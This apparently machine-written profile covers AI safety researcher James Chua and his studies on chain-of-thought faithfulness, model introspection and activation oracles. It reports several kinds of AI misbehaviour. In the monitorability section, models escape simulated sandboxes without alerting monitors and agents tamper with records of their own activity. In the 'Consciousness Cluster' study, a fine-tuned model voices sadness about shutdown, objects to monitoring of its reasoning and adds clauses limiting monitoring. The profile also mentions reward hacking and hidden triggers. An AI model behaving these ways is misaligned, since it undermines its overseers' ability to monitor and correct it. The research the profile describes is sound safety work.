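# James Chua: career and research in AI safety

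## From machine learning engineer to Truthful AI

James Chua is an AI safety researcher at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, directed by Owain Evans. Chua's papers, most of them from 2024 and 2025, examine whether a language model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer, what a model can report about itself, and how training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on other tasks.

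Nearly all of this work relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A safety researcher might fine-tune a model on deliberately bad examples and then look for side effects. Much of the work also concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This text can leave out the reasons the model reached its answer, even though it reads like an explanation.

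### Engineering and open-source tools

Until 2023 Chua was a machine learning engineer with no publications. The public record of his work from that period is mostly code. Slist, a Python package on Chua's GitHub account, dates to November 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. It replaces Python's built-in list with a version that a programmer can filter, sort, group and flatten in one chain of commands. Each command returns a new list and leaves the original unchanged. The package also works with type checkers, tools that catch certain mistakes before a program runs, such as trying to add up a list of words. It has a small following, but its PyPI page lists a release from November 2025, well after Chua had changed careers.

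A second package, conditionme, is closer to research. It retrains language models in the style of a decision transformer, a method that turns learning from rewards into a prediction problem. A post titled *a library for safety research in conditioning on rlhf tasks* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, appears to describe the same package. Developers commonly teach a model human preferences by training it towards outputs that a second model scores highly. Conditioning puts the score in the prompt instead, so the model learns to write text that fits the score it is given. Users then ask for a high score.

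Other researchers had already done this with two labels, good and bad. Chua argued in the post for using numbers because they keep information that two labels discard, and because a user could request a score higher than any in the training data, such as 2 when the maximum was 1. He left open whether this would produce better text. The idea of requesting a higher score came from Tomek Korbak, who later wrote a paper with Chua. Chua published the post while the library was still in early development, partly so that readers could tell him if it was useless before he spent more time on it.

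### MATS, June 2023 to March 2024

Chua wanted to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Chua passed the first application screening at a few alignment organisations, but every application ended in rejection. Chua then quit the engineering job and joined the summer 2023 cohort of MATS, a programme that places new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

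The mentor was Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Perez's trainees worked on making chains of thought more transparent. Chua started in June 2023 and stayed through the programme's extension until about March 2024, when the group submitted its paper. The paper was on bias-augmented consistency training, a method that makes a model's reasoning less easily swayed by misleading hints. Miles Turpin also mentored the project, and Chua credits Turpin with showing what kind of alignment research other researchers find interesting. Edward Rees, a co-author, taught Chua command-line and coding tricks during long stretches of pair programming. The two also built and maintained a large collection of tests for language models, work that Chua remembers as painful.

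Chua learned more about judgement than about code. The main research lesson was to run the smallest experiment that will most change your beliefs. Perez illustrated this with fine-tuning. Before spending the time to fine-tune a model on some behaviour, a researcher can put a handful of examples of that behaviour into the prompt and see what the model does. Prompting only approximates fine-tuning, but it is much faster, and a clear failure hints that the fine-tuning experiment may not be worth running. By the end of the programme, Chua could often predict which experiments Perez would ask for at the weekly meeting.

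The other lesson was that clear writing is part of research. After a talk by the AI safety communicator Rob Miles, Chua reasoned that most safety researchers will not be present when someone builds human-level AI, so they can affect what happens only if the people who are present have read and understood their work. Chua's slides for the meetings with Perez were poor at first, but improved after fellow trainees began reviewing them beforehand.

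Scholar Support, the programme's coaching service, gave some of the advice. Chua learned to ask, "Would I be surprised if the draft were still unfinished the day after it was due?" The answer was usually no, which helped identify what needed attention first. Chua had tended to argue for a position in disagreements, and learned instead to keep asking questions until the other person's view made sense.

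Chua doubts that the first paper would have happened without MATS, since an engineer outside academia, at an organisation that does not publish, has few ways into research. Coming from Singapore, where few people work on alignment, Chua also valued meeting researchers in Berkeley and London. This is the view of one participant for whom things went well, and Chua's enthusiasm may not have been typical. Participants valued the coaching from Scholar Support at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a minority who valued it highly must have pulled the average up. In its own retrospective on the cohort, MATS considered it too early to evaluate career benefits.

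### From Perez's group to Evans's

Chua kept working with Perez's collaborators through 2024. With them he co-wrote a paper on image attacks against vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. ML Anthology, a database of machine learning publications, lists him fourth of sixteen authors, after Rylan Schaeffer, Dan Valentine and Luke Bailey. They found that images that broke one model's safeguards generally failed to break another's.

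That same year Evans took Chua on as a mentee. The clearest overlap between the two groups is a 2024 paper on introspection, which tests whether a model has information about itself that it could not have learned from its training data alone. Felix Binder was the first author and Chua the second, and Perez, Turpin, Korbak and Evans were co-authors. ML Anthology lists nine entries under Chua's name, but five are versions of the image-attack paper and two more appear to be the workshop and conference versions of a single study. That leaves four distinct papers, one of them led by Chua, all from the 2024 or 2025 editions of two large machine learning conferences and their workshops.

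Around the start of 2025, Chua turned the lesson about slides into a guide, *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, written with Hughes. In it, they introduce themselves as former MATS trainees working under Evans and Perez respectively. Evans also lists the guide among his own posts, so the mentors may have contributed to it. Much of the guide is about saving a busy mentor's time. It recommends that the first slide recap the decisions from the last meeting and state whether the experiment worked, because the mentor will look for sanity checks and missing controls if it did, and help find out why if it didn't.

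The more interesting advice is about making results easy to attack. Chua and Hughes want the exact prompt on the slide, along with error bars, so that people in the meeting can criticise the experiment itself and need not take the conclusion on trust. For a success rate p measured on N samples they use the standard error

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

and multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval. With a success rate of 50% on 10 samples, the interval runs about 31 percentage points in each direction, which is close to knowing nothing. With 1,000 samples it shrinks to about 3 points. The formula covers only the luck of the draw. Chua and Hughes warn that results also vary with the wording of the prompt and with the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, and the formula misses both.

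Chua at first spent one or two days on each set of slides, and later half a day. Making the slides also helped improve the experiments, since a wide error bar is a reminder to collect more samples and an empty space beside a bar can mean a control is missing. One commenter disagreed that slides were worth this much time, writing that crummy ones are fine and that nobody should waste an hour to save an audience five minutes. The same commenter made a useful statistical correction: when a claim is about the difference between two numbers, the error bar should be on the difference.

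Chua later showed the same care about what a chart measures in a remark on LessWrong about OpenAI's fine-tuning service. If a researcher fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer only "True" or "False", a model that guesses at random should be right half the time, but OpenAI's accuracy chart will show 0.83. The chart averages over tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and each answer includes two extra tokens that the model always gets right. One token at 50% and two at 100% average to 83%. A researcher who didn't know this could mistake a model that had learned nothing for a fairly good one.

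### Truthful AI and its people

Evans earned a PhD at MIT and worked on alignment at the University of Oxford before moving to Berkeley. According to an older version of his website, from about 2024, he was leading a then-unnamed "new AI Safety group in Berkeley". The group became Truthful AI, which is also the title of a 2021 paper on building AI that does not lie, with Evans as first author. It works out of Constellation, a Berkeley office that houses AI safety researchers. The group's research subjects include deception, dangerous capabilities and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances), according to MATS's *Truthful AI* page, which describes the projects open to trainees.

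Truthful AI also studies out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts scattered through its training data, with none of those facts in the prompt. In earlier work by Evans and collaborators, models trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could afterwards say in words whether the coin was biased. But in another of their studies, a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was 9th Chancellor of Germany" could not automatically answer who the ninth chancellor was. In both studies, the researchers trained a model on one thing and tested it on something related that the training never stated. Many of Chua's later experiments have this form.

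Jan Betley is Chua's most frequent co-author apart from Evans. Betley took a similar route, working as a software developer for more than a decade before moving to AI safety in 2023, spending 2024 as Evans's mentee and then joining Truthful AI. Anna Sztyber-Betley worked with Chua and Betley on two studies. The first was on whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. The second, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic also worked on, was on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection to it. Mia Taylor led a 2025 paper, with Chua as second author, on reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose. Taylor also co-authored a paper that Chua led that year on reasoning models and hidden triggers.

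Chua was first author of two of the group's 2025 papers, that one and a study with Evans alone on whether reasoning models are more open about what influences their answers. For the others, Chua joined projects led by other people. Betley led the group's paper on emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful or deceptive behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Chua was not an author of that paper but contributed to the follow-up work.

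It is unclear when the mentorship became a job. By autumn 2025, Evans had listed Chua among his former mentees, with Truthful AI as his current role. Evans also asked experienced researchers interested in collaborating or in research scientist positions to contact him or "my colleague" Chua. The latest direct evidence of Chua's post is from that autumn. MATS lists Evans and Betley as the mentors for Truthful AI. Chua's absence from that list is little evidence that he has left, because it covers mentors and not staff.

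Chua was still doing research in 2026, answering technical questions about *Consciousness Cluster*, a study of how else a model changes after it is trained to say it is conscious, and preparing the study's trained models for others to download. Chua has also encouraged newcomers to write blog posts that explore a research direction, as a low-effort way to get feedback before anyone has hired them.

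On LessWrong, Chua has also described a change of mind about the "compute overhang" argument against slowing AI down. According to this argument, chips would keep improving if laboratories paused, so AI would leap ahead when work resumed, without the intermediate models that researchers could have studied. Some years earlier, Chua had found this persuasive and thought it good that the leading laboratories were using all the computing power they could get. Chua now thinks the argument overlooked the laboratories' effect on chip supply, since their demand led chipmakers to build more factories.

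Chua's rough estimate, the product of what Chua calls "vibe researching", is that installed computing capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year before ChatGPT. Had that rate continued, the world would have about a quarter of the capacity Chua expects in 2027. Closing that fourfold gap at the old rate would take about a year and a half, which fits Chua's figure of one to two years of acceleration. The estimate's weakest point is its assumption that the old rate would have continued without the laboratories' demand. Chua argues that the original argument now looks less sound and that similar arguments deserve suspicion, but does not claim that the lost time outweighs the value of the models researchers got to study.

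## Does a model's written reasoning show why it answered?

A hint in a question can change a language model's answer without appearing in the model's reasoning. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), by Chua, Rees and colleagues, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On a multiple-choice question about oil spills, the model reasoned that spills usually leave fewer nutrients for plants, which supported option A. When the prompt hinted at B, the model argued that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients overall. The second argument reads as well as the first, so a user could not tell from it that the hint had changed the answer.

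A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reveals what influenced the answer. This is hard to check directly because the computation inside a model is too complex to read. Chua and his co-authors instead call an explanation faithful if someone who reads it can correctly predict what the model will do on other relevant inputs. A person who had read the argument about oil breaking down would wrongly expect the model to choose B with or without the hint. Under this definition, unfaithful reasoning is a kind of inconsistency, which researchers can measure and train models to reduce.

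### Training a model to ignore hints

Turpin, a mentor of Chua's MATS group, and colleagues had shown in 2023 that if every example in a prompt has the answer "(A)", a model tends to give reasons why the next answer is "(A)" too. To counter this, the group used bias-augmented consistency training.

The researchers gave GPT-3.5 neutral questions and saved its reasoning. They then added a hint to each question, in which the user suggests that a particular option is correct, and fine-tuned the model to respond with the reasoning it had given without the hint. They used 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses, half with a chain of thought and half with only an answer. They also mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to keep the model from getting worse at following them.

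The training doesn't require correct answers, because it only teaches the model to give the same reasoning with a hint as it gives without one, whether that reasoning is right or wrong. The researchers picked the hinted option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If the hints had always been wrong, the model could have learned to reject whatever a user suggested.

This is useful when people can't check the reasoning themselves. The researchers read 971 responses to MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, many of which were too hard for them to answer. In 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses, the model followed the bias and gave a logically coherent argument that supported its answer. A human grader could easily reward such an argument. After the training, the figure was 15.1%.

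For most biases, the main measure was the biased reasoning rate:

biased reasoning rate = (how often the model gives the hinted wrong answer with the hint) − (how often it gives that answer without the hint)

The group trained on questions from three datasets and tested mostly on four others. They tested nine biases but trained on only one, the user's suggested answer. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own neutral answers to neutral questions. The table gives the rates in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, the rate is how often the model changed its answer.

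| Bias | What sways the model | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Are you sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer already stands on the model's side of the chat | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Wrong example | An example in the prompt has the wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
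| Black squares | A square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | In the examples, every good bet happens to win | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | The prompt contains irrelevant trivia about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Answer order | Two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained biases | | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Biased reasoning fell by 86% for the trained bias and by an average of 37% for the other eight. The control accounts for some of this, since it cut the same rates by 28% and 12% without showing the model any hints. The remaining effect is still large. The spread to other biases matters most because nobody can list in advance everything that might sway a model.

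The gains were uneven, though. Training barely helped when the prompt contained a wrong argument, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from the prompt, not just an answer. It did no better than the control at reducing bias from the order of the answer options. The method needs a neutral version of the prompt, and none exists in this case because the options have to come in some order. The model also did not become more consistent when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. Accuracy fell slightly on neutral questions, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on unusual tasks that require repeating a user's mistake.

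The method also does not make a model mention its influences. In a manual check of 1,040 biased answers, GPT-3.5 acknowledged the user's suggestion 4% of the time before training and never afterwards. The reasoning is more faithful because the suggestion has less influence on the answer. Readers still get no warning of any other influence that survives the training.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a later paper by Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports more worrying results. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that train a model to respond consistently, including Chua's. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they tended to increase sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Depending on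 the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to strengthen already stable behaviour and weaken erratic behaviour.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 paper, in which a form of sycophancy fell more than any other bias. The 2024 paper started with GPT-3.5, an ordinary model, while Africa and Mani started with a model they had trained to confirm users' arithmetic. It is unclear how much of the disagreement this difference explains. But Chua's method copies whatever the model does on neutral prompts, so it offers no protection if that behaviour is already bad.

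### Do reasoning models mention the hint?

A model could also be faithful by using a hint and mentioning it. Chua and Evans then studied this in reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before they answer. They published results for two such models in *Inference-Time-Compute* (2025) on 15 January. They later added R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

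Chua and the MATS group had already spent about two months on another kind of test, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in which a researcher cuts a chain of thought short or inserts a mistake, then makes the model answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning apparently did not affect it. Chua objected that a model can work out 10 + 10 without any written steps, so this test could never show that its reasoning about 10 + 10 was faithful. A model might also notice the inserted mistake and would normally point it out, but having to answer at once prevents it from doing so.

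The new study again used hints, which Chua and Evans call cues. They gave each model MMLU questions with and without a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Cues made the reasoning models switch to the cued answer around 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% from chance and small changes in wording. Chua and Evans kept only the cases in which the model switched, and used a second language model to judge whether the reasoning described the cue's effect. To count, the reasoning had to suggest that the model would have chosen differently without the cue, not just repeat the professor's opinion.

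With the professor cue, R1 passed this test in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Qwen reached 68% and 47%, while the best ordinary model reached 13%. Rates were lower for subtler cues. R1 mentioned the black squares in 25% of cases, and the best ordinary model did so in 3%. For a long argument in the prompt, the figures were 34% and 2%. When a user said the answer seemed wrong and asked "Are you sure?", every model's rate was close to zero. Chua and Evans speculate that training makes some influences, such as an expert's opinion, more acceptable to mention than others.

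Reasoning models also scored much higher than ordinary models on a measure that penalises false alarms. Chua and Evans calculated this score because reasoning models write two to five times as much, so they may mention everything, including cues that had no effect. Instructions alone did not explain the difference, since telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not help significantly.

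Chua and Evans's preferred explanation is the way the models were rewarded in training. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looked like. Developers of ordinary models often use a reward model, a second model that scores the whole response, and it may score a tidy argument higher than an honest one. Chua and Evans did not have the companies' reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, one mentioning the cue and one not. Excluding ties, GPT-4o scored the response that left out the cue higher 63% to 71% of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. This result is suggestive, but GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the companies' reward models. A model can also learn to mention cues by imitation. A Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning mentioned the professor 48% of the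 time, while the original Llama almost never did.

Chua and Evans found that rewording the judge's instructions changed every model's rate in a similar way, which preserves the ranking but makes any single percentage hard to interpret. Even at 59%, R1 did not mention the professor in about two of every five cases where that cue had changed its answer. The test also covers only one planted influence at a time, on exam questions. It would miss information hidden in coded form in the reasoning, and it provides little evidence about a model with something to conceal, a subject Chua studied later in "Thought Crime".

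Researchers at Anthropic soon got lower figures in a similar test with several types of hint. R1 mentioned the hints 39% of the time on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. For a more troubling group of hints, including one that gave the model information from unauthorised access, R1's rate was 19%. The researchers also tested whether rewarding correct answers makes reasoning more faithful, as Chua and Evans had suggested. It did at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

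*Lie to Me* (2026) later reported 74.8% for R1, but it used more explicit hints and a judge with a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. The version of R1 may also have changed. The difference between 39% and 74.8% is therefore not evidence of progress, and neither figure can be treated as R1's true level of honesty. All of these tests found many cases in which a hint changed the answer and the reasoning never mentioned it.

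### Will the reasoning stay readable?

Written reasoning can help a supervisor catch bad behaviour even when it is imperfect. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. Researchers call a model monitorable to the extent that a monitor, often another AI model, can catch it misbehaving. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that this is different from faithfulness. Faithfulness is about how the model's computation relates to its text, while monitorability also depends on what a monitor can learn from that text. For example, a model might leave out why it picked an exam answer but still have to write down a plan for a long and difficult task.

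In a 2025 comment on LessWrong, Chua was "relatively optimistic" that reasoning would not turn into "neuralese", an internal form of reasoning that people cannot read. One reason was that companies that use AI should want true reasoning, because it helps them find mistakes. Users of R1, for instance, could see from its reasoning when it had misunderstood an instruction. OpenAI had also advised against training models to produce nice-sounding reasoning. Chua worried, though, that only 1% of users might care about true reasoning, too few for the big laboratories to notice. In the replies, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could shift the whole market and thought it more useful to persuade friends at the companies.

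Chua's other reason was that moving the reasoning out of the text had little technical benefit. Models learn mostly from human language, and they can learn from each other's written reasoning only if they share a language. They are also bad at working through several steps in a single pass through the network, without writing anything down.

In early 2026, the evidence still looked encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that models had trouble controlling what their reasoning contained, even when told to. That makes it hard for a model to keep a plan out of its reasoning.

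By November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Models can do more without written reasoning as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

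This weakens Chua's technical argument, which relied on models being weak at unwritten reasoning. Developers remove that weakness as a side effect of making models better at predicting text, a central aim of AI development. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected further evidence for the same link and called on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. Training on other models' reasoning, which Chua expected to keep the text in natural language, may also make that text easier for a model to control.

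AISI's tests of new models before release support this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

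Newer models were also better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this unprompted. In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting the monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor checked only the model's actions, so the result isn't direct evidence about written reasoning. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

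Chua predicted that reasoning would stay in natural language, and so far it largely has. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning remained transparent, 凤凰网科技 reports. Chua was optimistic because readable reasoning would let people see roughly what the best models are thinking. That is now less certain, because a model can write clear English while doing more of the important reasoning outside the text. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

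Developers may be able to train models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), by Bakker, Anwar and two co-authors, describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning that makes its output easier to predict. Like Chua's 2024 method, it does not require correct answers for training. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. It is less clear whether the method would help with the hints in Chua's experiments, because when a hint led GPT-3.5 to argue for B, its reasoning already made that answer easy to predict.

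## What models can report about themselves

Another way to learn about a model is to ask it about itself. But language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about AI, so a model's description of itself may only repeat what others have said about similar systems. Several of Chua's papers test whether models' answers do more than repeat that text.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

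*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defined introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and is neither contained in nor derivable from its training data. In practice, a fact counts as introspective if the model reports it correctly and a second model, given the same information about the first, does not. Binder and Chua contributed equally to the paper.

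The test therefore uses two models, A and B. The researchers record how A responds to many prompts and fine-tune both models on these records to predict features of A's responses. They then test both models on kinds of prompts that were not in the records. If the records contain all the useful information, B should do about as well as A, so a better result for A may mean that it has access to information the records lack.

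Suppose a prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country. There is no correct answer, but A answers "Honduras". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask A what the second letter of its response would have been. The right answer is "o". A has to reply without writing any steps, so it must arrive at Honduras internally and then work out the letter. B has seen only A's responses to other prompts, so it has to guess which country A would pick. The researchers also ask whether a number A would have given is even or odd, or whether A would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option.

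Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while a second model trained on records of that behaviour predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. Training the second model on more records did not close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model further to change its behaviour and asked it to predict its own behaviour again. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself in the first round would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

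Even the best models predicted their own behavior incorrectly about half the time, and the researchers found no sign of introspection in GPT-3.5. Before the fine-tuning, models had no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. The trained models failed on questions about longer pieces of writing, and the training did not carry over to a test involving sycophancy or to other tests of self-knowledge.

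The main objection came from readers of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper. They suspected that fine-tuning had only taught A to ignore the words "if you were asked". A would then just be answering "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?", and it would beat B because a model tends to continue the same list in the same way twice. One reader compared this to fitting two kinds of statistical model to two halves of a dataset. The two linear regressions may agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic regression, even though neither is introspective.

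Chua and his coauthors agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter. They had already suggested that A runs the prompt internally and then reasons about the result, which they call self-simulation. They replied that this still gives A a fact that B could not learn from the records. People can also learn about their own values this way, for example by imagining themselves at the lever in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves several people but kills one. Similarly, a model that can tell it would choose the wealth-seeking option knows something about its own tendencies.

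This reply meets the paper's definition, but it also shows how narrow the definition is. A model can use self-simulation to predict what it would do, which researchers can already find out by running the prompt. Self-simulation does not explain why the model would do it, and it is little help with questions such as whether a model is suffering, where nobody has an answer to check against. Binder, Chua and colleagues chose to test behaviour because it can be checked. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they describe their subject more modestly, as one specific capability among the many that human introspection includes.

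*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a second objection, that B might predict A badly just because the two models differ in their training data and in how they learn.

Later tests of the same idea had mixed results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no advantage for self-prediction when two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained on claims about themselves and each other. Model size may partly explain this, since GPT-3.5 had failed too.

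*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. On one benchmark, the training made the model more typical of models in general, and so easier to predict even without querying it. An accurate measure of self-knowledge has to subtract the resulting gain in predictability.

### Describing a habit nobody named

*Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025) tested whether models could describe their own behaviour without being trained to do so. Betley led the study, and ML Anthology lists Chua as fifth of six authors. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples that showed a certain behaviour but never described it, then asked the models about themselves.

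*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the behaviours. In one, the model learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one, and in another it learned to write insecure code. The third was a game in which the model had to get someone to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or letting the person guess the aim. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on the first behaviour answered "Risk-seeking" when asked to describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. Models trained on insecure code could say that their code was insecure.

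Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the effect in open models with very little retraining, confined to a single layer. All of the risk-seeking model's answers showed awareness of its habit, as did 85% of the insecure-code model's. In the word game, the figure was 56% to 66%, depending on the word. The researchers got nearly the same results without retraining by adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal state. The vector for risk did little for insecure code, and vice versa, so the models had apparently not acquired a general awareness of their habits.

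This could happen without introspection. If fine-tuning pushes a model towards the idea of risk in everything it writes, the model will both make risky choices and describe itself as "risky". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead treats the steering-vector result as evidence of an introspective mechanism. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which the paper also describes, is better evidence for introspection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately, which a general shift towards one idea would not explain.

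For safety, it matters whether a model that has become harmful will report it. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which made them broadly harmful, and then on correct answers to reverse the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 after the first fine-tuning and 0.14 after the second. Their measured harmfulness fell much less, from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because the researchers scored only the worst of ten responses to each harmful prompt. But the smaller models in particular described themselves as mostly harmless when they were still doing considerable harm, so a model's report that it is harmful is more informative than a report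 that it is safe.

### Asking a second model

A model may also refuse to give information it has. *Activation Oracles* (2025) avoids this problem by putting the questions to a different model. The paper works with activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Adam Karvonen was first author and Chua second, with Evans and Marks as advisers.

The researchers fine-tune a copy of a model, called the oracle, to accept activations as part of its prompt, alongside a question in English. The training set has about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about another conversation's hidden instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the activations used in training come from a fine-tuned model.

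The researchers then tested the oracle on models that were hiding information. Some had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing tool that looks inside the model. Its lead was smaller on a task with hidden instructions, 59% to 52%. On three of the four tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every other method, including those that only question the model.

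An oracle that misses the secret word in four of five attempts is too unreliable to certify a model as safe. Its correct answers can also be hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from the text, as any reader could. This is less of a problem for the secret-word test because the word never appears in the text.

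### Training a model to say it is conscious

A model's statements about itself might also affect how it behaves. GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious or has feelings. In *Consciousness Cluster* (March 2026), first author Chua and his colleagues trained it to claim that it is conscious and has feelings, and looked at what else changed. They take no position on whether any model is conscious. They studied this claim because some models already come close to making it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, says it may be conscious, in line with the document Anthropic wrote to guide its training.

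The fine-tuning used 600 short questions and answers in which the model claims to be conscious and to have feelings but still calls itself an AI. The researchers then tested 20 preferences that these examples did not mention. The fine-tuned model's answers sometimes expressed sadness about shutdown. They also expressed a wish for memory that lasts between conversations, objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and claimed that it deserved moral consideration. The largest changes concerned self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. Its answers about wanting a physical body and about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, did not clearly change.

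The researchers trained several other versions of GPT-4.1 to check that the claim of consciousness was responsible. One learned to say it was running on a toaster, and Chua reports no significant difference between its behaviour and that of the original. Another learned to deny, in equally short answers, that it was conscious. A third learned to say it was a conscious human and behaved somewhat differently from the version that claimed to be a conscious AI, which suggests that the latter was not simply imitating a person.

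Two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, shifted in the same directions as GPT-4.1, but less. Prompting GPT-4.1 to act as if conscious had a much stronger effect than the fine-tuning did. Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 resembled the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on several preferences without any extra training.

The fine-tuned model stayed cooperative on practical tasks. It helped even when it said a task conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers did not see it sabotage anything. When a simulated user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. The researchers don't count this as misaligned, because the user had asked for its contribution and it did not hide what it was doing. On a separate test, in one of ten prompt settings, it talked about wanting unlimited autonomy so that it could keep helping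 users.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, note that these tests did not measure general ability. They used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and compared them with copies trained in the opposite direction. The more human-like models were better at resisting questions that invite sycophancy, but worse at answering truthfully. The training was of a different kind and the models were much smaller, so the results are only weak evidence of what might have happened to GPT-4.1.

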